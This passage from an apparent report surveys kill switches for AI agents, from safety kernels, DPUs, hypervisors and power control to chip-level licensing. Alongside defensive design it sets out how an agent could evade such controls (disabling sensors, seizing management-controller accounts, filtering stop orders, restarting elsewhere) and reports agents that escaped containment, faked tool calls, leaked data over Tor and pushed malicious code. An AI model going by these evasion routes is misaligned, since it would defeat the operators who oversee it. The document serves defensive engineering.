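Dobrin and Chmiel of ARYA Labs have built a modern version of Anderson's reference monitor, called the Unfireable Safety Kernel. It runs separately from the agent and decides whether each consequential action may go ahead. If the invoice agent used it, a payment request would have to pass four checkpoints: at the web gateway, in the application, at the tool call and in the software library that contacts the kernel. Any of them can block the request. If the kernel's response is missing, unreadable or wrongly signed, the payment doesn't go through.

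The agent also can't start unless it can reach the kernel, and it must stop taking consequential actions if it loses contact for longer than a set time, so it gains nothing by crashing the kernel. The kernel records every approval in a log that also needs the operator's signature, which requires a key the kernel doesn't hold. An intruder who took over the kernel could still approve payments, but could not produce a log that would pass inspection.

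For the main test, Dobrin and Chmiel copied a production system in which an AI system modifies its own components. They gave the copy an adversary whose goal was to rewrite the parts that limited it. Of 1,000 attempted modifications, the kernel allowed 296 harmless ones and refused all 704 that targeted the protected parts. With the kill switch on, it refused another 300, including 91 harmless ones. A separate campaign of 6,240 requests, many with forged permissions, also produced no bypass.

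The developers chose the kinds of attack to test, so the 704 attempts were not a random sample of all possible attacks, and a capable agent would look for a kind they hadn't thought of. The same result from a random sample would put the kernel's true failure rate below roughly 0.4%, with 95% confidence. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that the tests provide no evidence about attacks outside their list and that they have not yet brought in an outside team to attack the kernel. They also checked only whether the kernel approved or refused each change, not whether the approved changes took lasting effect.

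They proved mathematically that one function correctly refuses requests when the kernel has been failing. That function has only twelve possible combinations of inputs. The code that signs approvals and maintains the log is much more complicated, and they rely on ordinary tests for it. The kernel as a whole does not yet meet Anderson's requirement of complete analysis.

The design also assumes that the operator's machines are trustworthy and that the adversary can't read the operator's signing key. Neither assumption would have been safe at OpenAI in July. That is the main argument for moving the control to other hardware, such as a data processing unit (DPU) on the server's network path, or into the chip itself.

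### Emergency stops, safety systems and rockets

For decades, engineers have kept stops independent of the machines they stop. Lee and colleagues observe that in industry, the ability to halt a process lies in its surroundings rather than in the process itself. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 immediately cuts power to the moving parts. Category 1 keeps the power on to bring them to a controlled halt, then cuts it. Category 2 also brings them to a controlled halt but leaves the power on afterwards.

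An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time after the power is cut, so braking it first can be safer. Pausing an agent while leaving its credentials valid is closer to category 2, which the standard doesn't allow for emergencies.

The 1997 edition required a category 0 emergency stop to use only hard-wired electromechanical parts. It could not depend on software or on a command sent over a network. Later editions allow programmable electronics that meet separate safety standards, so an emergency stop can now use software, but only software with much stronger evidence of reliability than the program running the machine.

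In refineries and chemical plants, one set of computers controls the process by adjusting valves and heaters. A separate safety system, usually with its own sensors, processors and valves, automatically shuts the process down if the pressure or temperature passes a limit. IEC 61511, the standard for these safety systems, requires the two to be separate enough that the control system can't compromise the safety system.

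Suppose, for illustration, that a plant's control system fails dangerously once every 10 years, and its safety system fails one in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together about once in 10,000 years. But if one control failure in ten also disables the safety system, perhaps because they share a power supply, both fail together about once a century, and a more reliable safety system would hardly reduce that rate. For an agent and its kill switch, the shared part is more likely to be an administrator account than a power supply.

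Rockets need a stop that works when the vehicle's guidance has failed. A large rocket flying from a US launch range carries a flight termination system, which can destroy the vehicle or cut its thrust if it strays towards people. Traditionally, the system has its own batteries, antennas and radio receivers, and a safety officer who works for the range, not the launch company, sends the command. Some newer rockets carry a computer that triggers the system automatically, using software separate from the guidance software.

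An independent stop ensures that the order gets through, but the order may still not have the intended effect. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the termination system fired its charges when the rocket went off course, but the vehicle took about 40 seconds to break up. These examples also apply only partly to AI agents, because a saw, a refinery and a rocket are each in one place, whereas an agent's payment order may already be at the bank by the time the agent is stopped.

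### The Triton attack

In 2017, intruders used malware called Triton to attack the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They moved through the company's networks to a workstation that engineers used to program the system's Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, and loaded their own code from there. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent unwanted changes, but someone had left it in the programming position.

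A first shutdown in June looked like an equipment fault, and the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. In August, some controllers detected a code mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the plant down again. This time investigators found the malware, which the security company FireEye described publicly in December. Nobody was hurt, but the intruders had gained the means to disable the plant's protection against explosions and toxic leaks.

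The Triton attack is strong evidence that a separate safety system is not enough. The plant's safety system ran on different hardware from its control system, so it was independent of faults there. But intruders who got into the network could reach both systems, and a workstation could reprogram the safety controllers.

This supports a stricter principle, that the operator has to separate the kill switch from everything the agent can reach, including the accounts and machines used to maintain the switch. OpenAI's agents could threaten the company's monitoring tool without breaking it, because they could read its sensors' credentials in a central store.

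The key switch would have made Triton much harder to carry out if staff had turned it back. A kill switch for agents could similarly require someone to be physically present to change its rules. This would be inconvenient when operators needed to update the rules in a hurry, and after enough urgent updates they might leave the key in as well.

### Objections to an outside layer

The outside layer can be independent of the agent's software even though it usually contains software of its own, which can have bugs and be attacked. A DPU runs programs, and the Unfireable Safety Kernel is itself a program. If the agent has no account on the outside layer and can send it only a narrow range of requests, an agent that takes over the harness still has to find another way in. A small program with one job also offers fewer possible ways in. The benefit disappears if the same administrator password opens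 both layers, which happens easily in companies that manage all their machines from one place.

A harder problem is that an outside layer has less information about what the agent is doing. It may detect a £4,000 payment to a supplier but not the email that persuaded the agent to send it. Galileo put its checks inside the agent's process for this reason, so that they could inspect every step and not only what crosses the boundary. Dobrin and Chmiel accept that such products can observe more than their kernel can, and suggest using both, with the product supplying the rules and the kernel enforcing them.

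Detection and enforcement can be separate: a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can raise the alarm, and a simple outside control can cut the agent off without having to interpret that reasoning. The weak point is the information the monitor receives, since OpenAI's agents experimented with faking their own tool calls. The outside control should therefore have a few triggers that don't depend on what the agent reports about itself. It could count payments or detect a connection to an unfamiliar address. Such crude triggers will miss a single well-disguised fraud, but they are more likely to catch an agent that sends 500 payments in a minute.

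Independence also adds delay and expense. In one test with 20 requests at once, the slowest 1% of the kernel's responses took about half a second or longer. An agent making five tool calls a second has 200 milliseconds for each, so it would sometimes have to wait. On ARYA Labs' production machine, presumably under a lighter load, the kernel met a 10-millisecond limit. Its performance worsened with 100 requests at once, and Dobrin and Chmiel haven't yet measured it under sustained heavy use. A fleet making 10,000 calls a second would need many copies of the kernel, or would have to send it only the calls that matter, such as paying an invoice but not looking one up.

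A control that only cuts the network in an emergency doesn't need to approve every call, so it adds much less delay. But it can't refuse a single bad payment and let the rest through. Dobrin and Chmiel warn that an attacker could overload the kernel, which would stop the agents safely but still leave the company with an outage.

The expense is easier to justify for agents that pose more risk. IEC 61511 sets different levels of reliability for safety systems according to the risk they have to reduce, and a company could do the same for its agents' stops. An agent that drafts replies for a person to send can probably make do with a stop command in its harness. An agent that can send payments or change other agents' permissions should have a stop that it can't access with its own credentials.

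## Which controls outside the agent's machine can stop it today?

A company may already own part of what it needs to stop an agent from outside the agent's machine. Most data-centre servers contain a small second computer for remote maintenance, and many racks have power strips that an administrator can switch off over the network. In 2026, security companies and the chip maker NVIDIA introduced products meant for agents.

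The table orders the main controls by how much of the agent's machine the operator still has to trust. It begins with a sensor on that machine because many companies will start there, although the sensor isn't really an outside control.

| Control | What the operator still has to trust | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the same machine | The operating system and the sensor | An agent with administrator rights |
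| Gateway for tool calls | Whatever forces the agent's traffic through the gateway | Tools the agent can reach directly |
| Hypervisor | The hypervisor and the processor, but not the agent's operating system | An agent that finds a flaw in the hypervisor |
| DPU | The card, and its position on every network route | Traffic that never crosses the card, and anything the rules permit |
| Management controller | The controller's firmware and accounts | Work that restarts on another server |
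| Remote power control | Nothing on the machine itself | Work that restarts on another server |

None of these controls can recall a request that another company has already accepted.

### Sensors on the agent's machine

CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch in November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, a product for monitoring agents. Guardian uses the Falcon sensor that CrowdStrike's customers already run, and covers agents that run locally on Windows and macOS, according to NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian*. This makes it easy for existing customers to adopt, and CrowdStrike (2026) claims to have sensors on hundreds of millions of devices.

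*CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's argument that the control belongs on the device because an agent reasons, plans and runs code there. The code does run there, but the reasoning usually happens on a model supplier's servers, and an agent on a cloud service may run where no sensor is installed.

Reports differ on whether CrowdStrike's kill switch can already stop an agent on the machine where it runs. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes that ability as available immediately, but TechRadar reports that only the gateway version is ready. Buyers should ask CrowdStrike which version they are getting, because a gateway can't end a process on a laptop.

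An administrator has to trigger CrowdStrike's kill switch. A rival product from Trust3 AI can also activate automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. Requiring a person to approve the shutdown prevents some shutdowns over false alarms, but the agent keeps working while that person decides.

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than identifying the right one in time and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga has a commercial interest in that view, but CrowdStrike seems to accept some of it, since it plans to buy Fiddler, whose software would let customers reconstruct what each agent did and why.

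The larger problem is that the sensor shares a machine with the agent. Ransomware gangs that gain administrator rights on a Windows computer often load a legitimate driver with a known flaw and use it to shut down the security software. A capable agent with the same rights could do the same. A sensor should be enough to stop an invoice agent that a fraudster has tricked, but it would have been a poor last defence against the agents that took over OpenAI's cluster in July.

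### OpenShell and tool gateways

NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on September 28, 2026, partly in response to reports of agents escaping test environments. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* describes the platform's three layers. The application layer holds the model, its tools and its data. The runtime layer, which includes the open-source software OpenShell, places the agent on a machine and enforces its access rules. The infrastructure layer supplies the hardware and network, and includes Sentry, a monitor that runs on separate hardware.

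OpenShell gives each agent its own sandbox and checks what the agent tries to do with files, programs and the network. NVIDIA says it checks the program involved, the destination, the method and the path. An agent could therefore install a verified skill but not run an unreviewed program. The operator might let the invoice agent read one folder of invoices and send requests to the bank's payment service, and refuse everything else. The operator can change the rules while the agent is running, so a new rule that refuses every request works as a kill switch.

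NVIDIA claims that even a compromised agent can't override these rules or leak private data. Preventing overrides depends on the sandbox. OpenShell runs on the same machine as the agent and relies on the operating system to keep the sandbox closed. An agent with permission to email suppliers can put private data in an email, so preventing leaks depends on what the rules allow.

OpenShell is still stronger than a check inside the harness. NVIDIA's internal attack team recommends operating-system controls because they cover every process in the sandbox, however it started. The team also considers it mandatory to block outbound connections except to known addresses.

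A gateway on a different machine keeps working even if the agent takes over the machine it runs on, but it can stop only the calls that pass through it, so the operator has to close the other routes. The NCSC recommends denying network access by default and allowing only the connections a task requires. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC also suggests proxies that insert credentials into an agent's requests without showing them to the agent. If the invoice agent gets around the gateway, it has no credential to give the bank, so the bank refuses its requests.

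An incident at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows why it helps to refuse connections by default. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, declared an incident and stopped all related evaluations, but the agent had already submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. Blocking unknown destinations would probably have prevented the Tor connection, which monitoring only detected. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that summer that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

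### Hypervisors, Firecracker and Nitro

A hypervisor is a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Even if an agent has complete control of a virtual machine, the hypervisor can freeze that machine, save its memory, disconnect its network or delete it. To interfere, the agent would have to escape through a flaw in the hypervisor. Such flaws are rare, but in March 2025 Broadcom fixed several in its VMware products that attackers were already using.

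Firecracker, which Amazon released as open source in 2018, is a small program for creating virtual machines. It has roughly 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, a widely used alternative, has more than a million. The smaller codebase has fewer places for a flaw, but Firecracker still relies on the much larger Linux kernel. A Firecracker machine starts in about an eighth of a second, which makes it practical to give each agent session its own machine and delete that machine afterwards.

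The servers that Amazon rents out run on a system called Nitro, which moves networking and storage onto separate cards and leaves only a thin hypervisor on the main processor. Amazon built it so that its own staff have no way to log in to the host and read a customer's data. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design in 2023 but did not try to break into working machines. It found no gap in the design that would undermine Amazon's claims.

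Firecracker and Nitro isolate virtual machines, but the customer still has to order the stop through Amazon's control plane. Amazon's standard firewall for virtual machines tracks open connections, so deleting a rule may not immediately cut a connection that the rule had allowed. Responders who quarantine the invoice agent this way could leave it connected to the bank's server. To cut the connection at once, they also need a network access control list. If the virtual machine belongs to a group that Amazon keeps at a fixed size, Amazon may also start a replacement when they stop it.

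These controls are much harder for an agent to disable than CrowdStrike's sensor, but they provide less detail. The sensor can tell two agents on the same machine apart, whereas a hypervisor stops the whole virtual machine, so a company running twenty agents on it has to stop them all. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine avoids this.

### Sentry and the BlueField-4

A DPU can enforce rules without relying on the server's main processor. According to NVIDIA, its BlueField-4 DPU has its own processor and network hardware. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD, a design for a group of racks that work as one system, the card sits on the path between the agent and its model. Sentry, which runs on the card, can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary.

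Sentry uses NVIDIA's DOCA software. In a description from before Sentry's launch, NVIDIA sets out the three parts of DOCA that inspect or block activity:

- Flow is a firewall. It can block a connection by its address and port, even when the contents are encrypted.
- Vault controls files. The card presents networked storage to the server as if it were a local drive, so every request passes through the card. Vault checks which process wants which file, and whether it wants to open, read or write it.
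- Argus reads the server's memory directly, without any software on the server. It works out which version of Linux is running, uses a map of where that version keeps its records, and compares the running programs with a list of expected ones. It can flag an unexpected command line, for example.

Lockwood explains in *vera bluefield 4 stx* that Flow and Vault can refuse a request themselves, but Argus reports what it finds to an outside security system. So if Argus detects a hostile program that hasn't yet used the network or a protected file, something else has to stop it.

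With these parts, a quarantine of the invoice agent would probably go like this:

1. The operator allows the agent to reach its model, the accounts database and the bank's payment service, and nothing else.
2. On a fraudster's instructions, the agent breaks out of its OpenShell sandbox and tries to contact an unfamiliar server.
3. The connection reaches the BlueField-4, which drops it because no rule permits it. Argus may also report an unexpected program.
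4. Sentry blocks the agent's other connections, including the one to its model, so the harness can't get another step.
5. The agent's process and memory stay on the server for responders to inspect.
6. Responders end the process once they have the evidence they need.

The card can do everything up to the fifth step by itself. Ending a process on the main processor normally requires the server's operating system, hypervisor or management controller, and the agent may control the operating system by then.

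NVIDIA claims that Sentry can act within milliseconds. A response that fast would usually come before the agent's next tool call. But the claim can apply only once the agent has broken a rule, and an agent may spend much longer misbehaving within the rules.

Sentry is also a reference design, a blueprint that equipment makers and customers build from, and it needs supported hardware. Its speed and reliability will depend on each installation. The chief executive of Scale AI, which uses the design, praised it in the launch announcement, but a customer's praise can't replace a test in which outsiders attack it.

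### What a DPU misses

WWT, a company that installs these systems, says BlueField-4 enforces rules mainly on Ethernet traffic between racks. Much of an AI system's traffic stays inside a rack or a single server. Graphics processors in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, a direct connection that doesn't pass through the card, and two programs on one server can exchange messages through its memory. Argus might flag an unapproved program, but it would have difficulty detecting two approved programs passing on stolen passwords.

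Encryption also limits what the card can inspect. Flow can block an encrypted connection, but the traffic must be decrypted somewhere before anyone can read what the agent sends to its model. An operator who decrypts it on the card can inspect more, but must keep the decryption keys there.

The card lets permitted actions through even if it can read them, so the invoice agent can still pay a fraudster through the bank's approved service. Limits on the amount or number of payments probably belong in the gateway, which handles the payment requests.

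Hostile software that controls the operating system can rearrange the records that Argus looks for, so NVIDIA goes too far in calling the server's memory the "authoritative source of truth" about what is running. In 2007, the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska showed that software on machines with AMD processors could make a memory-reading card receive different contents from those the processor used. Hardware has changed a great deal since then, so her demonstration doesn't prove that anyone can fool Argus, but it is a good reason to include this kind of attack in any independent test.

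### Who controls the DPU?

NVIDIA also states that attackers can't tamper with or bypass the rules on the card. That depends on who can change the card's software. NVIDIA signs the firmware, and the data centre's owner installs the software and sets the rules. A company that rents the server usually does neither, so it needs to agree with its cloud supplier on who will order a quarantine and how quickly.

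The card may also be accessible from the server itself. On earlier BlueField cards, the default settings let a server administrator install new software on the card unless the owner turned on a restricted mode. Without that mode, an agent that took over the server might have been able to replace the software meant to contain it. Anyone installing BlueField-4 should check the equivalent setting before relying on the card as a kill switch.

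The rules may also change automatically. NVIDIA describes a system in which the card sends its data to AI software, whose analysis can adjust the rules on the card. This could help against a new kind of attack. But the data describes the agent's behaviour, so an agent might act in a way that leads the software to relax a rule. The operator should let the software tighten the rules by itself but allow only a person to loosen them.

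### Management controllers and power

Most servers contain a second computer, called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor and usually its own network port, and it works even when the server is off, as long as the power supply is live. Technicians use it to restart crashed machines remotely.

The controller typically offers two ways to shut a server down. A graceful shutdown signals the operating system to close its programs and switch off, so an agent that controls the operating system can block it. A forced shutdown cuts power to the main board without going through the operating system, so it is independent of the agent.

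Even a forced shutdown is only as secure as the controller's accounts. On many servers, an administrator on the machine itself can create a new controller account through an internal connection that requires no password. An agent with full control of the server could do the same and gain access to the controller meant to shut it down. Some manufacturers let owners restrict this connection, and owners of servers that run high-risk agents should do so.

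Attackers can also reach the controllers over the network. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in widely used controller software that let an intruder bypass the login. By June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Owners should therefore keep the controllers on a separate network that no agent can reach, and update them as carefully as the servers.

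Operators can also physically disconnect the network. Digitalisation World's *Stopping AI agents from running riot*, an opinion piece, argues for hardware that does this automatically when security software detects an agent deviating from its purpose. Unlike cutting the power, this preserves the contents of the server's memory. But if nobody has to approve the disconnection, a false alarm will cut off everything on that link, and if an agent has disabled the security software, the disconnection may never be triggered.

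Remote power control requires the least trust in the server. An administrator sends a command to a networked power strip, and the server shuts off whatever its software is doing. Many servers have two power supplies on separate circuits, so the administrator has to cut power to both. Some servers start again as soon as the power returns, unless the owner has changed that setting.

The agent may restart on another server after responders cut the power. Companies often use a scheduler, a program that decides which server runs each job. Kubernetes, a popular scheduler, normally waits about five minutes after losing contact with a server, then starts replacement copies of that server's jobs on others. Responders can keep the invoice agent from restarting this way by removing it from the scheduler's list before they cut the power.

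Database engineers have used remote power control for decades, which is good evidence that it works. In a practice called fencing, when one server in a cluster stops responding, the others may force its power off before taking over its work, so that two servers don't change the same data. But fencing is meant to let the work continue on another machine, while someone stopping an agent wants the work to stop.

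### Cutting the link to the model

The NCSC's interim guidance of August 20, 2026, advises operators to make sure they can cut an agent's link to its model as well as end its process. Cutting the link offers a way around the problem of restarts.

Cutting that link can work better than ending a process because a fleet usually has many processes and few models. The company with 2,000 agents may have copies, replacements and sub-agents that nobody has listed, but most of them probably get their next step from a handful of model services. If the company blocks those services, copies it has never found stop making decisions, and agents restarted by a scheduler can't reach the model.

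If each agent uses its own credential to reach the model through a gateway, the operator can block one agent's requests and leave the other 1,999 agents working.

Tasks that an agent has already started can keep running after it loses access to its model. A script that deletes old records, for example, will keep deleting them. When operators cut off the model, they should therefore also cut the agent's connections to its tools, and block other suppliers' models so that the harness can't switch to one.

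The model's location also affects whether cutting a network link can stop the agent. The NCSC's guidance includes a four-level scale for network restrictions, from unrestricted access to no external network at all. At the strictest level, the organisation hosts the model locally. That greatly reduces what the agent can reach, but if the agent and its model share one server, there is no outside link between them to cut. A DPU on that server's network path could not cut the agent off from its model.

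Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also recommends separating the systems that run the agent from those that run the model, where possible. An organisation can follow both pieces of advice by putting the agent and the model on different servers inside the same closed network, with a gateway or DPU between them. A company that can afford only one server can use a hypervisor to run them in separate virtual machines and cut the connection between the two, but if it doesn't trust the hypervisor, it will have to switch the server off.

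## Can the chip itself be made to refuse to run?

Switching off a server requires access to its power supply or its management controller. Researchers have proposed building a shutdown mechanism into the AI chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), so that it stays with the chip if the chip is moved. So far the proposals exist as papers, simulations and circuit designs.

Most proposals for chips that can refuse to run come from work on export controls and treaties, where the opponent is the chip's owner rather than an AI agent. An owner can open the case and attack the circuits, whereas an agent would have to persuade somebody to do it.

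### Stop orders and expiring licences

One kind of chip runs until somebody orders it to stop:

1. The chip starts and works normally.
2. Someone who holds the right key writes a stop order, gives it a new serial number and adds a code that proves who sent it.
3. The order travels to the chip.
4. A circuit on the chip checks the code and the serial number.
5. If both are valid, the circuit disables the chip or slows it down.

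The other kind runs only while it holds a licence:

1. The chip starts with no allowance and does no useful work.
2. Its owner asks an authoriser, such as a regulator, for a licence.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for a fixed amount of computing.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds that amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until it receives another licence.

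To stop a licensed chip, the authoriser simply doesn't renew. The first chip is fail-open and the second fail-closed.

| | Stop order | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone blocks the messages | The chip keeps running | The chip halts when its allowance runs out |
| Time to stop after the decision | Almost none, once the order arrives | However long the remaining allowance lasts |
| A thief has the signing key | The thief can stop chips, and perhaps restart them | The thief can keep chips running |
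| Nobody has the key any more | Nobody can stop the chips | The chips halt and nobody can restart them |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that expiry is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block a stop signal. That is convincing when the owner doesn't want to stop. But when a company is shutting down its own agents, a stop order is dependable and much faster than waiting for expiry, provided the company can send it over a network the agents can't reach.

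### A stop order on the chip

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, presents a working circuit design for the first kind of chip. A trusted monitor outside the chip decides when to act and sends a 64-byte message. The chip uses a stored secret key to check that the message is genuine and a counter to reject copies of earlier messages. A valid message makes the chip stop or slow down.

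The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or about 1.4 microseconds at 1 GHz, which is somewhat slower than most data-centre GPUs run. An agent making five tool calls a second spends roughly 145,000 times as long on each call. The circuit would also occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area, so neither speed nor cost is a serious objection to it.

Forzani wrote the circuit at register-transfer level, a detailed description that engineers can develop into a chip, and verified it in two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched state correctly. These tests don't show how a manufactured chip would behave if an attacker disturbed its voltage or tried to extract the key. A data-centre GPU also has far more memory traffic for the circuit to monitor, and stopping a large model may require stopping many GPUs together.

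Delivering the message is harder than checking it. The circuit monitors data on its way to the GPU's memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the model can observe. But the message has to pass through the ordinary system to get there, and an agent that controls the server might filter it out. Forzani tried hiding the message in ordinary-looking sentences. A language model turns their meanings into numbers, which carry the hidden bytes. An agent that knew what to look for might still detect the sentences, which were odd enough for statistical analysis to pick out, or the decoding program, which left a recognisable pattern of activity on the GPU.

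If each valid message switches the chip between on and off, a responder could turn the chip back on by sending a second stop order when the first seemed to fail. Separate "stop" and "resume" commands would be safer.

### Offline licensing

HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes an early licensing proposal for an extra processor whose certificate a regulator would periodically renew. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version, called offline licensing, that manufacturers might add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level program stored on a device.

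In the paper's example, a licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. Suppose the regulator issues it as licence 42 for a chip called A7:

1. The regulator puts the chip's identity, the licence number and the allowance in a small file and signs it with a private key.
2. Chip A7 checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the licence is for A7, that 42 is higher than any licence number it has used before, and that the allowance makes sense.
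3. The chip permanently records that it has used licence 42 and adds 10^15 cycles to its meter.
4. The meter counts down by one with each clock cycle. It measures running time and not what the chip computes, so a weather simulation uses up the licence as quickly as an agent does.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another unused licence. If it has none, it displays an error message and refuses to compute until it gets one.

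At 1 GHz, this licence lasts a million seconds, or 11.6 days. In July, OpenAI's agents were online for almost exactly that long before the company's monitoring tool raised an alert. A licence that began when the agents reached the internet would have expired less than two hours after the alert, and a regulator who didn't know about the problem would have renewed it.

If a fleet's chips renewed at different times, about half would still be running 5.8 days after the authoriser stopped issuing licences. Petrie suggests letting a chip store several licences to avoid interruptions, but a chip with three spares could run for about another 35 days. The regulator could limit hoarding by requiring signed evidence from the chip that it had used its earlier licences.

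Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner, but Petrie estimates that in the firmware version, a chip's tamper-resistant memory may have space to record only tens or hundreds of used licences. With space for 100, hourly licences would fill it in about four days. A chip could instead request fresh approval each time and include a random number, so that the reply worked only once. It would then need a working connection to the authoriser, a problem that leases for agents share.

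Offline licensing therefore looks much better suited to making stolen chips useless than to stopping an agent that is sending fraudulent payments.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a more ambitious design. The UK research funding agency ARIA paid Petrie and colleagues to study it. The design puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, which can check them against a set of rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the enclosure erases the secret keys inside and can permanently disable the chip.

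A FlexHEG licence can set much more specific limits than a number of clock cycles. A regulator might audit a developer and then sign a licence allowing it to train models above a certain size until the end of the year. The guarantee processor would count the calculations in each training run and check the licence before letting a run go over the limit. After the licence expired, it would block large runs but could still allow small ones. The rules could instead require a licence for any use, which would make the mechanism a full off-switch. The processor could also block the chip if its owner missed a required update, which might be due every three months, for example.

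Petrie and colleagues designed FlexHEG mainly so that rival countries could verify each other's promises about AI development without revealing their secrets. It is less suited to stopping a misbehaving agent, because an agent that runs on a finished model may break no rule about training, and the guarantee processor can't determine what happens to the model's output after it leaves the enclosure.

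FlexHEG is also far from ready. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts hardware-enabled mechanisms in its lowest category of readiness, for technologies without a functional prototype, and gives data-centre-level controls its highest rating. Forzani's more recent circuit is a small advance, but it does much less than a guarantee processor would have to do.

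### The Guillotine hypervisor

An ordinary hypervisor shares the processor with the virtual machines it controls. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, want to end that arrangement for powerful models, because a model might learn about the hypervisor from traces it leaves in shared parts of the chip. They ask for these hardware changes:

- Separate processor cores for the model and the hypervisor, each with its own memory. The model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory.
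- Private control lines that let the hypervisor pause a model core, inspect or change its contents, and switch it off.
- A memory lock that prevents the model from adding new program code or rewriting existing code.
- No direct access from the model's cores to GPUs, storage or networks. The model leaves each request in a shared area of memory, and the hypervisor decides whether to carry it out.
- A limit on how often the model can interrupt the hypervisor, so that it can't overwhelm it with requests.
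- Attestation, so that an administrator can verify the hardware and the hypervisor before loading a model, and tamper-resistant construction.

The hypervisor can quarantine the model by cutting all of its connections while leaving its memory intact for inspection. More severe levels switch everything off and disconnect the cables, or destroy the building's equipment by fire or flood. Guillotine also combines a stop order with expiry. The hypervisor and the administrators' console regularly exchange signals, and if either misses one, the system powers down and disconnects itself.

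This would be a strong defence against an agent that had taken over its own operating system. It might not have prevented the July incident, though, because OpenAI's agents got out through a package service they were supposed to use. A Guillotine hypervisor whose rules allowed that service would have passed on the same requests. The design would also need new processors, and Mickens and colleagues don't measure how much slower a model would run when every GPU request goes through the hypervisor.

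### Physical tampering

Firmware is the easiest of these protections to attack. An attacker can load altered firmware and briefly disturb the chip's voltage as it checks the signature, which may cause the check to pass. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports such controls and says they would reduce the number of working smuggled chips, though they aren't meant to provide perfect security.

A sealed enclosure is harder to defeat. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that nobody has publicly broken any security device now on sale with the top US government rating, although someone broke an older IBM device. AI chips give off much more heat than those devices, so manufacturers would have to adapt the enclosures.

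Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for a licence. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as directing data left or right. It generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. The licence grants a usage allowance that resets to zero whenever the power goes off, so restarting the chip requires fresh approval. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use around 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100 GPU.

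Having many blocks doesn't help if they all have the same flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs with different kinds of cryptography. The main aim is to prevent someone from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. That makes sense for export controls, but eight GPUs in one server can be enough to run a large model, so someone determined to keep a single agent running would need to unlock far fewer.

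A company that wants to stop its own agents has less reason to worry about physical attacks, since it owns the chips. But an agent could still trick a technician into changing the hardware, so Mickens and colleagues recommend regular inspections.

### Theft of the master key

Forzani's circuit stores the same secret key that the sender uses. If all chips shared one key, an attacker who extracted it from one chip could command them all, so each chip should have its own. The licensing designs mostly avoid this problem because the chip needs only a public key, which can check a licence but not create one.

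The private key is still worth stealing, because whoever has it can issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends requiring a quorum of independent parties to approve its use, keeping it in secure hardware, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

Recovering from a theft would be difficult in the 2025 design, however, because the manufacturer builds the public key into the circuit, where neither an attacker nor the authoriser can replace it. The affected chips would accept the thief's licences for as long as they worked. In the firmware version, an update could change the key, but so could an attacker who controlled the updates.

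### Chips already in use

Older chips will lack any switch that manufacturers build into new ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones from frontier AI development. If manufacturers had started in October 2026, the displacement would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

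That estimate may be too optimistic for stopping agents. A chip too slow to train the newest models can still run an existing one, so agents could use unlocked chips for years afterwards.

Changing the firmware would be faster. Petrie estimates that a proof of concept might take three months and a more robust version six. Public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary features, since it checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware and blocks a return to older versions. But owners would have to install an update that lets somebody else disable their chips. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Owners who planned to misuse their chips would have the strongest reason to refuse the update.

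### Stopping innocent work

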